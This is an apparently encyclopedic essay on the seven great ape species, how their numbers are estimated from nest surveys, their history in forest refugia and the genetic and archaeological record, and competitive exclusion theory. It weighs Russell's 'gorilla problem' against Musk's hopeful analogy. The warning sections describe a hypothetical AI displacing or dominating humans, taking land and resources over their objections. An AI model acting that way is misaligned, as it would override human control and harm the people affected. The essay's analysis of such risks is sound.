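# Great apes in forest refugia, their decline under human land use, and the prospect of a human niche beside AI

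## The living great apes and the argument about AI drawn from them

The great apes are large, tailless primates that live in the forests of equatorial Africa, Borneo and Sumatra. Humans belong to the same family, but "great apes" here means the other seven living species: the chimpanzee, the bonobo, the western and eastern gorillas, and the Bornean, Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans. Their forests have shrunk and most of their populations are falling, mainly because of human farming, logging, mining and hunting. Since at least 2018, people discussing artificial intelligence have compared the apes' situation to what might happen to humans living beside more capable machines. Some take the apes' history as a warning, while others find it reassuring because humans, the more capable species, have let the apes live and even guard some of them.

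### Seven species and their forests

Chimpanzees have the widest range of the African apes. They live in 21 countries, according to State of the Apes' *Ape Socioecology*. Most inhabit evergreen forest, though some communities live in dry woodland or in savannah with strips of forest. They eat mostly fruit, along with leaves, seeds, honey, ants and termites. They also hunt small mammals, including other primates, which makes them the most carnivorous of the apes. Bonobos resemble chimpanzees and have a similar diet, but eat less meat. They live only in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the Congo River separates them from both chimpanzees and gorillas.

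Gorillas live in ten Central African countries. They eat ripe fruit and ground-level greenery, and rely on the greenery when fruit is scarce. Mountain gorillas, a subspecies of the eastern gorilla, have little fruit available in any season and feed mostly on leaves, pith, stems and bark. Orangutans, which eat mainly fruit, once ranged across much of southern Asia and now survive only on Borneo and Sumatra. According to State of the Apes' *Apes Overview*, female orangutans give birth every 7.6 years on average, the longest interval of any primate, so a population replaces lost adults very slowly. The largest great ape populations in both Africa and Asia live in swamp forest below 500 metres.

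### How many remain

No single survey covers all seven species, so any table of totals mixes dates and methods. The figures below for chimpanzees, bonobos, western gorillas and Bornean orangutans come from State of the Apes. The chimpanzee range is a simple sum of the ranges for four subspecies. *African great ape populations by range country* reports that western gorilla numbers had probably fallen by another 13% between the 2013 estimate and the end of 2018, which would leave about 315,000.

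The eastern gorilla total combines two subspecies. The *Abundance Annex* to a later State of the Apes volume lists between 5,001 and 10,000 Grauer's gorillas, well above the 3,800 in the earlier volume. Censuses in 2015 and 2018 add 1,063 mountain gorillas, a figure repeated in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026). A new mountain gorilla census is complete but its total has not been published; a Ugandan official told Xinhua that early data show growth. The Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutan figures are the most recent and come from *Population status of Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans*, for which Hadi, Siregar and colleagues surveyed both species between 2021 and 2023.

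| Species | Estimated wild population | Date of estimate | IUCN status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | roughly 300,000–670,000 | published 2010–2019 | Endangered | State of the Apes |
| Bonobo | at least 15,000–20,000 | published 2016 | Endangered | State of the Apes |
| Western gorilla | about 362,000 | 2013 | Critically Endangered | State of the Apes |
| Eastern gorilla | roughly 6,000–11,000 | 2011–2019 | Critically Endangered | *Abundance Annex*; Xinhua |
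| Bornean orangutan | about 100,000 | 2015 | Critically Endangered | State of the Apes |
| Sumatran orangutan | 11,694 | 2021–2023 | Critically Endangered | Hadi and colleagues |
| Tapanuli orangutan | 716 | 2021–2023 | Critically Endangered | Hadi and colleagues |

The status column comes from the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which grades species by their risk of extinction. A species can qualify for a category because its population is small or because it is falling fast. The main thresholds for Critically Endangered, the worst category short of extinction in the wild, are fewer than 250 mature individuals, or a fall of more than 80% over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. For Endangered, they are 2,500 and 50%. A species with hundreds of thousands of members can therefore be Critically Endangered if it is declining fast enough.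 Western gorillas are in that category, while bonobos, perhaps a twentieth as numerous, are classed as Endangered.

The bonobo figure is a minimum, because surveyors have covered only about 30% of the species' historic range. Max Planck Society's *Protecting the world's bonobo stronghold* (2024) reports 8,000 to 18,000 adults in a single national park. The Tapanuli figure is already out of date. Meijaard, Wafiy and colleagues (2026) found from spatial data that landslides set off by extreme rain in late 2025 probably killed about 11% of the largest Tapanuli population, or some 58 animals.

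### From nests to numbers

Surveyors seldom count great apes by looking at them. The animals live at low density in thick forest, and what they leave behind is easier to find. An ape old enough to have left its mother's nest builds a sleeping platform of its own, usually a fresh one each evening, and the platform stays visible for months. Orangutans also build nests for daytime rests, as *Bornean orangutan nest identification using computer vision and deep learning models* notes, while their young rely on the mother to build. So surveyors count nests and convert the result with a short formula:

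D = N / (p × r × t)

Here D is the number of apes per square kilometre, N is the number of nests per square kilometre, p is the share of the population that builds nests, r is the number of nests each builder makes per day, and t is the number of days before a nest decays out of sight. The denominator is the average number of visible nests per ape at any moment.

In the survey by Hadi and colleagues, for example, teams walked 208 straight lines, most of them a kilometre long, and measured how far each nest lay from the line. People miss more nests farther from the line, so the researchers used the drop in sightings with distance to calculate how much forest each walk effectively covered. In Sumatran orangutan forest, a walk was equivalent to a complete count of a strip 14.3 metres wide on each side of the line. The teams found 908 nests along 141 kilometres of lines in that forest. This is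 equivalent to fully searching about four square kilometres and finding some 220 nests per square kilometre.

For the conversion, they set p at 0.89 and r at 1.8. They used four values of t, depending on altitude and soil, with 194.4 days for lowland forest off the peat. The product of p, r and t is about 311 standing nests per orangutan, and dividing 220 by 311 gives 0.7 orangutans per square kilometre. This rough estimate is close to the published average of 0.67, which the researchers calculated with a statistical model. The model relates nest numbers to forest structure, peat, human population density and other conditions, then predicts a density for every square kilometre of the range. All the strips together cover under six square kilometres of a range of about 18,700, so the estimate for nearly all of the range depends on the model.

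The published 95% interval for the number of Sumatran orangutans runs from 10,949 to 12,518, or about 7% either way. It covers uncertainty in the model's coefficients and scatter in its predictions, but not uncertainty in the three conversion values, which were held fixed. Changing one of these, the decay time, can halve the density estimate. The same 220 nests would mean 0.96 orangutans per square kilometre with the shortest of the survey's four decay times, 142.9 days, and 0.48 with the longest, 284.8 days.

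The problem is greatest for the rarest species, the Tapanuli orangutan, which lives only in Batang Toru. An earlier study there measured a decay time of 501.5 days. Hadi and colleagues did not use it because they wanted their results to be comparable with the previous survey of Sumatra. Using it across the whole area would cut the estimate of 716 by roughly half or more. However, the teams recorded fewer nests right beside the line than a little farther out, a sign that they missed some, which would make the estimate too low.

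Other surveys have wider intervals. In the Malaysian state of Sabah, on Borneo, researchers flew 5,491 kilometres of transects between 2014 and 2017 and recorded 96,580 nests. From these, *Changes to Sabah's orangutan population in recent times* estimates 9,558 orangutans, with a 95% interval of 6,815 to 15,129. Estimates can also jump without any change in the population. The Max Planck Society's *More Sumatran orangutans than previously thought* explains that the accepted figure for Sumatra rose by 8,000, to about 14,600, because surveyors had looked in more places.

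In Africa, gorillas and chimpanzees often share a forest and build similar nests, so for some sites the *Abundance Annex* gives only a joint count. Most African totals also leave out infants, whereas the orangutan formula includes them through p. The table is good enough to distinguish hundreds of animals from tens of thousands. A difference between two surveys is evidence of a trend only if both covered the same area with the same methods.

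### The warning

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the warning its best-known name, the "gorilla problem", in *Human Compatible* (2019). The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that also contains much more intelligent machines. Matthew Butterick quotes the central passage in *Domination*, an essay on AI risk. The passage begins about ten million years ago, when the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Russell imagines asking gorillas how they feel about the outcome and expects a very negative answer: "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." The complaint is about dependence on humans much more than population size, so even a million gorillas living at human discretion would still have the gorilla problem.

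Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had made a related point about land in 2018. He said in an interview for the television series "Axios on HBO" that when *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than the other primates, it "pushed all the other ones into a very small habitat". Axios' *Elon Musk* reports him saying that few mountain gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees were left, some in zoos and the others in jungles so confined that they were "sort of like big cages". He called this "one possible outcome for us". To avoid it, he proposed that humans merge with machines through brain implants that his company Neuralink was developing.

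Neither Russell nor Musk set the thought out as a step-by-step argument. The version below draws on both and adds an account of how the apes have survived until now. In it, "niche" means the conditions and resources a population needs to persist.

1. Great apes persisted for many thousands of years because people made little use of the land they lived on.
2. They declined when human use reached that land, though nobody aimed to be rid of them.
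3. What remains of them depends on human decisions.
4. Humans would stand to expanding AI as apes stand to humans.

Therefore, a human niche that rests on AI's lack of interest lasts only until AI finds a use for what is in it.

Premise 1 is a claim about causes, so it would fail if apes had long lived among dense human settlement, or if something other than human absence had allowed them to survive. It applies to places like the peat swamps of Sumatra, where orangutans live at higher densities than in the highlands. Hadi and colleagues attribute this chiefly to a steadier food supply, but think that sparse settlement and light hunting may also have helped.

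Much of the warning's force comes from the second half of premise 2. A company that clears forest for oil palm wants the oil, and it would clear the same forest if no orangutan had ever lived there. Hunters do set out to kill apes, but they want meat or money and have no wish to wipe out the species. If the apes lost their land this way, the claim that AI systems will bear humans no ill will offers little comfort. Premise 3 adds Russell's point about control, which applies as much to a well-guarded population as to a neglected one.

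Premise 4 is a different kind of claim, an analogy that fieldwork on apes could not establish. It holds only if AI's relation to humans is like humans' relation to apes in the ways that harmed the apes. AI would have to have some use for land, energy or materials and be able to take them over human objections. There are also obvious differences to weigh, since gorillas did not design humans and cannot bargain with them.

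The analogy may not require superior intelligence. Butterick extends Russell's pattern back through evolution, where one successful species after another has gained dominion over its forerunners, and then argues that a machine able to dominate humans could be "brutally stupid". He thinks it would only need some means of controlling people. In his account, it would harm them incidentally and without feeling, as a tornado destroys houses.

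The conclusion is narrower than the talk of extinction that often accompanies it. It gives no date, and it does not cover a niche that rests on something more secure than lack of interest, such as a treaty, mutual need or affection.

### The comfort

Musk has since used the same animals to make the opposite point. Humans could annihilate the chimpanzees and the gorillas, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan, and yet they try to preserve their habitats. Set out in the same way, the hopeful version looks like this:

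1. Humans have the power to exterminate the great apes.
2. They have not done so, and all seven species still live in the wild.
3. A good part of the reason is that humans care whether apes exist, and accept some cost to keep forest for them.
4. Humans would stand to expanding AI as apes stand to humans, and AI would care about humans in a similar way.

Therefore, humans could keep a niche beside AI even after AI had found other uses for it.

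The first two premises are hard to dispute. Premise 3 provides the explanation, and its best example is the mountain gorilla, whose small population appears to be growing under protection that tourists help pay for. Premise 4 borrows the warning's analogy and adds a claim about what AI would value. Someone could accept all the hopeful version's claims about apes and still reject this one, by arguing that human concern for apes comes from kinship, resemblance and a taste for wild places, a history that a machine need not share.

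The two versions also have different standards of success. Under the hopeful version, a species is preserved if some of its members survive, so the 716 Tapanuli orangutans in three separated populations count as a success. Every species on the list could survive in the jungles that Musk likens to big cages, and his two remarks do not strictly contradict each other.

The warning and the comfort differ on why apes are still there. In any given forest, apes may survive because nobody has yet wanted the land, which supports the warning, or because people stopped others from taking it, which supports the comfort. The two are hard to tell apart from a map. Hadi and colleagues count about 82% of Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans in forest with some protected status, but that percentage alone doesn't show whether the law kept out planters and loggers or only covered land they didn't want.

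## Forest refugia, and how far people were absent from them

The warning starts from the claim that apes persisted because people made little use of their land. This claim seems plausible partly because of a separate idea about ice ages. Over the past two and a half million years, tropical forest repeatedly shrank as the climate cooled and dried, and forest animals survived in the remaining patches, which biologists call refugia. These refugia protected apes from drought, but whether they also protected apes from people depends on who else lived there. People might even have sought out the same patches for their water and food when both were scarce in the surrounding country.

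Pollen, climate models and ape DNA can show where forest lasted and how ape populations divided. Evidence about people, mainly stone tools, pottery and animal bones, is much scarcer because wet forest soils destroy bone and few archaeologists have dug in them.

### Forest in a drying climate

African rainforest is unusually sensitive to drought. *Tropical forests in the deep human past* explains that much of it gets close to the minimum rainfall that rainforest needs, so a small drop can break a continuous forest into pieces. During the ice ages, the air was drier and held less carbon dioxide, and Africa generally had less forest than it has now. Much of the region was a patchwork of trees and grassland.

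The Dahomey Gap, a stretch of dry, open country in Benin, Togo and eastern Ghana, still divides the West African rainforest in two. It is now about 700 kilometres wide and may have reached 1,400 in the cool, dry phases of the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago (Mitchell, Locatelli and colleagues, 2015, *Environmental variation and rivers govern the structure of chimpanzee genetic diversity*). The forests on either side have different sets of animals, which biologists often cite in support of the Pleistocene refuge hypothesis. It holds that isolation in separate patches of forest produced many of today's species and subspecies.

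On this hypothesis, apes in separate patches stopped interbreeding when the forest between them died. Their gene frequencies then drifted apart by chance, fastest in the smallest groups. When the rain returned, the forest spread and some of the groups met and interbred. *Evaluating refugia in recent human evolution in Africa* lists three possible fates for populations caught outside a refugium: they could follow their habitat as it moved, adapt to the new conditions or die out.

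Geneticists can test the refugia hypothesis against a simpler one, in which genetic difference grows only with geographic distance. Blinkhorn, Zinner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying late Pleistocene and Holocene refugia for baboons* that, if refugia mattered, animals whose ancestors shared one should be genetically similar however far apart they live now. They should also differ from close neighbours whose ancestors came from a different refugium.

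In *Quantitative estimates of glacial refugia for chimpanzees* (2021), Christopher Barratt and colleagues mapped where chimpanzee refugia may have been. They related records of living chimpanzees to climate and estimated human population density, then applied the result to reconstructed conditions over the past 120,000 years, in steps of 1,000 to 4,000 years. The areas that stayed suitable largely matched refugia that biologists had already proposed, but also included up to about 60,000 square kilometres that nobody had recognised before. The short steps are important because comparing only the present with the last glacial peak, about 20,000 years ago, can miss large changes in between. Blinkhorn and colleagues found that such a comparison would have missed the true maximum and minimum of baboon ranges, which they modelled in the same way.

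Such models assume that an animal's present range shows which climates it can tolerate. If people drove chimpanzees out of areas with a suitable climate, a model based on where chimpanzees live now would tend to class those areas as climatically unsuitable. Barratt and colleagues included human density in their models, but this helps only to the extent that the estimates of ancient human numbers are sound.

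### What ape DNA records

Geneticists describe a population's history through its effective size, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population with the same genetic variation. It is usually well below the actual number of animals. Even one genome holds information about it, because an ape has two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. In a small population the two copies often descend from a recent shared ancestor and so differ little. Researchers count the differences stretch by stretch along the genome to work out how the effective size changed over hundreds of thousands of years.

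Genetic work on the Cross River gorilla, a subspecies of 200 to 300 animals in the hills between Nigeria and Cameroon, can reveal much about its past, but the dates are uncertain. In *Historical sampling reveals dramatic demographic changes in western gorilla populations*, Thalmann, Wegmann and colleagues (2011) compared it with its far more numerous neighbour, the western lowland gorilla. For the Cross River gorilla, they used 14 museum specimens about a century old and samples from 71 living animals. They analysed microsatellites, short repetitive pieces of DNA that mutate quickly, then simulated many possible histories and kept those that best reproduced the real data.

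In the best-fitting model, the two populations began to separate about 17,800 years ago, near the coldest part of the last ice age. They kept exchanging four or five migrants a generation until about 420 years ago. About a century later, the Cross River population began to shrink, and its effective size fell about sixty-fold, to 271. Thalmann and colleagues attribute the slow separation to forest that shrank and spread with the climate, and they think people most probably caused the late collapse.

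These dates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the end of gene flow runs from 200 to 16,256 years ago, and the interval for the first separation from 760 to 63,245. Some of these limits reflect the model's design, which allowed no event more recent than 200 years ago and no separation older than about 63,000, and confined the start of the collapse to roughly the last 6,300 years. Within that window, the data favour the past three millennia but do not narrow the start to a particular century. The argument that people caused the collapse also rests on timing alone, because the model included no records of hunting or clearance.

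*Comparative genomic analyses provide new insights into evolutionary history and conservation genomics* (van der Valk, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) uses 53 whole genomes to estimate that substantial gene flow between Cross River and western lowland gorillas ended around 80,000 years ago, which is older than any date the 2011 model could have produced. But only one of the genomes was from a Cross River gorilla, and some pairs of western lowland gorillas gave even older dates. In one of the study's two best-fitting family trees, the two subspecies also mix again later. If that tree is right, no single date describes their separation. The evidence for a recent collapse is firmer, because separate genomic work has also found rapid decline and inbreeding in Cross River gorillas over the last 100 to 200 years.

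Gorillas as a whole were declining long before that. Van der Valk and colleagues estimate that their effective population size was around 40,000 one million years ago and fell continuously from about 200,000 years ago, most steeply in the eastern species. This decline began too early for farmers to have caused it. Part of it may not be a loss of animals, because a population that splits into isolated groups can leave a false signal of shrinkage in its DNA.

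The same genomes show that Cross River gorillas share stretches of DNA with Grauer's gorillas, which live on the far side of the Congo Basin. Such stretches get shorter with each generation of breeding, so their length gives a rough estimate of when the two populations mixed. Calibrated against the Neanderthal DNA in living humans, the estimate is about 9,000 to 12,500 years ago, when the last ice age was ending and returning forest could have joined the populations for a time.

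Chimpanzees divide more sharply. In *Genetic Structure of Chimpanzee Populations*, Becquet, Patterson and colleagues (2007) analysed 310 microsatellites in 78 chimpanzees and six bonobos. Without using the animals' recorded origins, a program sorted them into four groups, which matched bonobos and the western, central and eastern chimpanzees that zoologists already recognised. Among the chimpanzees, the western group had split off first. Only nine animals had clearly mixed ancestry, and seven of those were born in captivity. The method could have missed low levels of interbreeding, though, and *Evidence for multiple past introgressions among chimpanzee subspecies during warming periods* reports several episodes. Its habitat models suggest that western chimpanzees could have met the other subspecies during warmer periods within the past 250,000 years.

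### Rivers as a rival explanation

Great apes are poor swimmers, so a wide river could divide a population even where the forest was unbroken. Mitchell and colleagues tested this in Cameroon, where the Sanaga River runs roughly along the border between two chimpanzee subspecies. They analyzed microsatellites from 187 chimpanzees and 604 sequences of mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to offspring.

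The results differed between the two kinds of DNA. In the microsatellites, differences in climate, vegetation and terrain accounted for 10% of the genetic variation, and adding distance and rivers raised this only to 13%. In the mitochondrial DNA, the environment accounted for 22% or 32%, depending on how the researchers measured genetic distance, and adding rivers raised the total to 56% or 72%. Mitochondrial DNA behaves like a single gene, so its history may differ from that of the whole population. The microsatellite model, however, left most of the variation unexplained. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that both rivers and environment contributed to the variation. Their models use today's environment, so the result is better evidence for the effect of local habitat than for ancient refugia.

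The case for rivers as barriers is weaker for bonobos. In *Genetic Structure of Wild Bonobo Populations*, Kawamoto, Takemoto and colleagues (2013) obtained usable mitochondrial DNA from the dung of 136 bonobos at seven sites and found 54 variants, 83% of which occurred at only one site. The distance between two sites was a better predictor of how much their bonobos differed than the number of Congo tributaries between them. The easternmost bonobos were also genetically closer to those in the far west than to those in between, a pattern that neither rivers nor distance easily explains. Only the Lomami River, in the east, looked like a possible barrier.

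Kawamoto and colleagues think that separate refugia explain the pattern better, partly because rivers would have been narrower and easier to cross in dry periods. Some researchers place those refugia in the middle of the southern Congo Basin, and others place them along the banks of the Congo and its main tributaries. The refugia may also be very old. *The mitochondrial ancestor of bonobos and the origin of their major haplogroups* dates the six main bonobo lineages to at least 380,000 years ago, so they first split several ice ages before the last one.

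The genetic evidence reasonably supports the idea that changing forest cover shaped the African apes, with rivers reinforcing some of the divisions. It has very little bearing on premise 1, because apes could have lived through every ice age in shrinking patches of forest with people camped beside them.

### Foragers in the rainforest

The anthropologists Thomas Headland (1987) and Robert Bailey and colleagues (1989) doubted that people had ever lived in tropical rainforest by hunting and gathering alone. Most of the plant matter in a rainforest is wood and leaves that people cannot digest. Wild yams and other starchy foods are scattered, and much of the game is lean or lives high in the canopy. The forest foragers anthropologists knew traded with farmers for crops. Perhaps, then, foragers could live deep in the forest only once farmers lived nearby. If so, premise 1 would be close to literally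 true for nearly all of prehistory.

Evidence from Asia counts heavily against this view. At Fa-Hien Lena, a cave in Sri Lanka, people lived largely off monkeys and giant squirrels from about 45,000 to 4,000 years ago, according to *Specialized rainforest hunting by Homo sapiens ~45,000 years ago*. For most of that time there were no farmers anywhere. People at the Niah Caves on Borneo also hunted tree-living primates between 50,000 and 35,000 years ago, although they got most of their meat from large hoofed animals.

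The African record was harder to interpret. *Social ties in the Congo Basin* reports that *Homo sapiens* was in the basin at least 40,000 years ago, with signs of continued occupation since before the last glacial peak. But a widespread type of stone tool there, the Lupemban, comes from places that were then a mixture of forest, woodland and savannah, so its makers could have found much of their food on open ground. Until recently, the oldest secure evidence of people in wet African forest was only about 18,000 years old.

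*Humans in Africa's wet tropical forests 150 thousand years ago* (Ben Arous, Blinkhorn and colleagues, 2025) pushed that date back more than eightfold. The team worked at Bété I, a quarry site about 20 kilometres north of Abidjan in Côte d'Ivoire. An Ivorian and Russian team had excavated stone tools there between 1982 and 1993 but had no reliable way to date them. In 2020 the new researchers found the old trench, cut back its walls and took 37 sediment samples. They dated the layers by measuring how long ago sunlight last reached the quartz grains in them, and checked the results with a second technique. Grains from the level of the deepest tools gave an age of 146,000 years, plus or minus 9,000.

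Plant remains from the same sediments indicate forest. Between 82% and 96% of the phytoliths, microscopic silica bodies that form inside plants, came from trees and shrubs. This is strong evidence because grasses and their relatives can produce up to 20 times as many phytoliths as broadleaved plants. The pollen came from plants typical of wet West African forest. One sample held pieces of oil palm flowers, which had probably dropped from trees at the site. The layer with the oldest tools contained no sign of dry grassland or savannah.

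The link between people and wet forest is therefore convincing, but it comes from a single site that can no longer be excavated. The original tools disappeared during the civil war of 2011, and quarrying destroyed the site soon after the new team sampled it. No bones survived, so the site cannot show what its people ate or whether they hunted apes. It also cannot show how many people lived there. The tools in the lower layer span about 150,000 to 55,000 years ago, which would fit either a permanent population or small groups returning now and then.

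The forest signal at Bété I continues through the dry periods, so Ben Arous and colleagues suggest that this part of West Africa may have been a rainforest refugium. The earliest tools at the site date from a glacial period, so if they are right, people were living in the refugium when forest animals most needed it.

### Farmers come and go in the Congo Basin

Farmers clear forest that foragers mostly leave standing, and farming came late to the forests of western Central Africa. *Climatic and cultural changes in the west Congo Basin forests* describes few, scattered settlements in the early Holocene, the warm period since the last ice age, and little sign that people affected the forest much. Around 3,500 years ago newcomers from Cameroon moved down the coast into Gabon and Congo with pottery and polished stone hoes. Ironworking arrived about 2,800 years ago, and the number of archaeological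 sites grew between about 2,000 and 1,600 years ago.

The newcomers probably spoke Bantu languages, a family that now has more than 500 members and 240 million speakers. *Phylogeographic analysis of the Bantu language expansion supports a rainforest route* reconstructs their movements from the family tree of the languages and dates their passage through the Central African rainforest to around 4,400 years ago. That is several centuries before the archaeological date for the coast. The first migrants may have been too few to leave much behind, or archaeologists may not have found their settlements.

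It is hard to tell how much forest the farmers cleared, because a worsening climate was also breaking it up between about 3,000 and 2,000 years ago. The gaps in the forest probably made it easier for Bantu speakers to move south. Tree cover shrank while the human population was growing, and pollen records of tree loss cannot easily distinguish clearing by farmers from the effects of drought.

Archaeological evidence from the Congo rainforest suggests that human pressure did not grow steadily. Dirk Seidensticker and colleagues (2021), in *Population collapse in Congo rainforest from 400 CE urges reassessment of the Bantu Expansion*, compiled 1,149 radiocarbon dates and 115 pottery styles from 726 sites in and around the forest. Human activity was intense from about 800 BCE to 400 CE, fell sharply between 400 and 600 CE, and did not become intense again until about 1000 CE. Seidensticker and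 colleagues suggest a long epidemic as one possible cause. Counts of dated sites are only a rough measure of population, partly because they depend on where archaeologists chose to dig.

Given this history, some of the forest where apes live today probably grew back over old fields and villages. As farmers died or moved away, trees could return and apes could move in from neighbouring forest, creating a refuge from people that nobody had intended. Nobody knows how many apes there were before, during or after the collapse, so this is an inference from what happened to the people. If it is right, human absence helped the apes much as premise 1 supposes, but the absence lasted for centuries and came after more than a thousand years of settlement.

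### How orangutans lost mainland Asia

Orangutans are the best reason to doubt that light human use was harmless. In the late Pleistocene they lived from southern China, at about 30 degrees north, through mainland Southeast Asia to Sumatra, Borneo and Java. Holocene remains come only from Borneo and Sumatra, according to *Rewilding the tropics, and other conservation translocations strategies*. Orangutans therefore lost most of their range thousands of years before the first oil palm plantation.

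People had reached the region well before this happened. *Oxygen isotopes in orangutan teeth reveal recent and ancient climate variation* gives an age of about 63,000 to 73,000 years for human remains at Lida Ajer, a Sumatran cave that also holds orangutan fossils. *Orangutans venture out of the rainforest and into the Anthropocene* (Spehar, Sheil and colleagues, 2018) reviews fossils, archaeology, genetics and behaviour, and argues that people have shaped the orangutan's distribution, numbers and ecology for at least 70,000 years. Mongabay's article on the review, *Its deja vu for orangutans devastated by climate change and hunting* (2018), describes an earlier crisis about 20,000 years ago, when orangutans faced a changing climate and a growing human population with new hunting technology.

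The most direct evidence of hunting comes from the Niah Caves. *Effective Population Size Dynamics and the Demographic Collapse of Bornean Orang-Utans* reports that orangutans make up more than 30% of the non-human primate specimens there. Some researchers think hunters wiped out orangutans across Borneo's drier forests, but others dispute this. The bones show that people killed orangutans, but not what share of the local population they killed.

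Hunters would not have had to kill a large share of the orangutans to cause a decline. At one birth every 7.6 years, a hundred adult females produce about 13 infants a year, of which six or seven are female. If hunters killed seven of the hundred females each year, the population would shrink even if no orangutan died of anything else. Because disease, accidents and infant deaths also reduce the population, the number that hunters could kill without causing a decline is much lower. A few families with spears or blowpipes could exceed it without clearing any forest. The monkeys of Sri Lanka breed faster, which may help to explain how people at Fa-Hien Lena could hunt them for some 40,000 years.

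A changing climate is a serious alternative explanation, and some researchers attribute the whole loss of range to it. The last glacial peak changed the extent and location of habitats across the region, and forest that suited orangutans may have disappeared from much of the mainland. But orangutans had lived in mainland Asia through earlier ice ages, before modern humans arrived. They are also less particular about habitat than their present range implies. They can live in degraded forest and eat poorer plant foods when fruit is scarce, so they should have been able to survive somewhere on the mainland or Java.

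Hunting alone doesn't explain where orangutans survived either, since people also hunted them on Borneo, where they still live. By historical times, the surviving orangutans were in dense rainforest with few human inhabitants. Climate and hunting could each explain this, because wet forest stayed suitable through dry periods and also tended to have fewer hunters. The two causes probably worked together, with climate breaking the range into smaller populations and hunting removing some that could otherwise have recovered. The fossil dates are too coarse to show how much each contributed.

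Genetic studies of later declines on Borneo disagree about timing. *Effective Population Size Dynamics and the Demographic Collapse of Bornean Orang-Utans* finds strong support for a decline after the first farmers arrived, though it does not rule out an effect of climate or earlier hunting. *Genetic Signature of Anthropogenic Population Collapse in Orang-utans* puts the start of the collapse in Sabah much later, at a median of about 210 years ago. Before the DNA data were included, the Sabah model gave a 62% probability that the decline began more than 10,000 years ago. The data reduced this to 1.4%. Commercial use of Sabah's forests began in 1890, after the median date for the start of the collapse, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the collapse could have begun in the logging era.

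Written records also suggest that orangutans became scarcer in forest that still stood. Naturalists have met them less and less often since Alfred Russel Wallace collected specimens on Borneo in the 1850s. *Declining Orangutan Encounter Rates from Wallace to the Present* argues that this is more likely because their density fell than because they learned to hide from people. *The historical range and drivers of decline of the Tapanuli orangutan* finds that many populations of this Sumatran species vanished while forest was still extensive, before commercial logging began in the 1970s and plantations in the 1990s. However, smallholders, fires and wars had already cleared much of the forest, and in the 1930s trees covered only 48% of the colonial district of Tapanoeli.

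### Unused, or used lightly?

If premise 1 means that people were absent from the apes' forests, it is false for at least some of those forests and unproven for most of the others. People were in wet West African forest about 150,000 years ago, on Sumatra by 63,000 years ago and in the Congo Basin by 40,000 years ago. Farmers later worked parts of the Congo forest for more than a thousand years before their numbers collapsed.

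The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that great apes persisted for many thousands of years in forests where people were few, killed apes no faster than births could replace them, and either left most of the trees standing or moved away long enough for them to grow back. For Africa this is partly a guess, because nobody has measured how densely people lived in those forests or how often they hunted apes. The evidence from Asia is better, and it shows that even light use of a forest can be too much for an animal that breeds so slowly. Orangutans probably disappeared from some forests that people had so far used only for hunting.

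## Why separate niches allow coexistence but do not secure land

Ecologists' standard theory of how one population displaces another concerns shared resources. Its central principle, competitive exclusion, is that two populations limited by the same resource cannot coexist indefinitely. People and great apes live mostly on different things, so the theory suggests that they should be able to share a region, and for long periods they did. But the theory covers only what happens when one population uses up something the other needs. It leaves out hunting and the clearing of forest for fields, which harmed apes far more than any competition for fruit.

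### Gause's experiments with Paramecium

The classic demonstration of exclusion comes from the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause. His book *The Struggle for Existence* (1934) describes how he grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that lives in water and eats bacteria. He kept *P. aurelia* and the larger *P. caudatum* in small tubes, separately and together, and fed them a fixed daily dose of one kind of bacterium. The bacteria could not multiply in the salt solution he used, so the food supply stayed steady. Every day he removed a tenth of each culture, counted the animals in it and destroyed them.

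Because the species differ in size, Gause compared their total volumes instead of their numbers. On the same food, *P. aurelia* alone levelled off at 105 units and *P. caudatum* alone at 64, so a unit of *P. caudatum* needed 1.64 times as much food. In a shared tube, both species grew until the fifth day, when there were about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. Those 25 units ate as much as 41 units of *P. aurelia* would have, so the tube held the equivalent of 106 units of *P. aurelia*, almost exactly the 105 that the food could support. From then on, one species could grow only if the other shrank, and *P. caudatum* declined until it died out.

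The outcome depended on both species needing the same food. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook figure based on Gause's work, shows *P. caudatum* surviving beside a third species, *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast. Which species won also depended on the bacteria in the tubes. Their waste held *P. caudatum* back, and Gause reports that without those bacteria it multiplied faster than *P. aurelia*.

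*The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) states that "complete competitors cannot coexist." This means that if two populations don't interbreed, live in the same place and occupy exactly the same niche, the one that multiplies even slightly faster will eventually replace the other. Hardin illustrated this with a hypothetical bank that has two depositors and pays one 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their joint savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, charging each in proportion to their balance. The depositor with the better rate eventually holds all the savings.

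Hardin also argued that observation alone can't refute the principle. If two similar species go on living together, an ecologist can always conclude that their niches differ in some way nobody has noticed. He thought this acceptable because scientists test whole theories, not single laws. But it means that evidence of separate niches for people and apes has to come from what each ate and where they found it, not from their long coexistence alone.

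### The Lotka–Volterra equations

Gause compared his results with equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had developed for competing populations:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂) / K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁) / K₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN₁/dt is the rate at which the first is changing. r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates when they are small and uncrowded. K₁ and K₂ are their carrying capacities, the numbers the area could support if each population lived there alone. The competition coefficient α₁₂ measures how much one member of population 2 slows the growth of population 1, compared with one more member of population 1. A value of 1 means the two effects are equal, and a value of 0 means the member of population 2 has no effect. α₂₁ measures the effect of population 1 on population 2 in the same way.

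The two populations coexist if each can recover from low numbers while the other is at its carrying capacity. When population 1 is very rare and population 2 stands at K₂, population 1 can grow only if α₁₂K₂ is smaller than K₁. Stable coexistence therefore requires both of these:

K₁ > α₁₂K₂ and K₂ > α₂₁K₁

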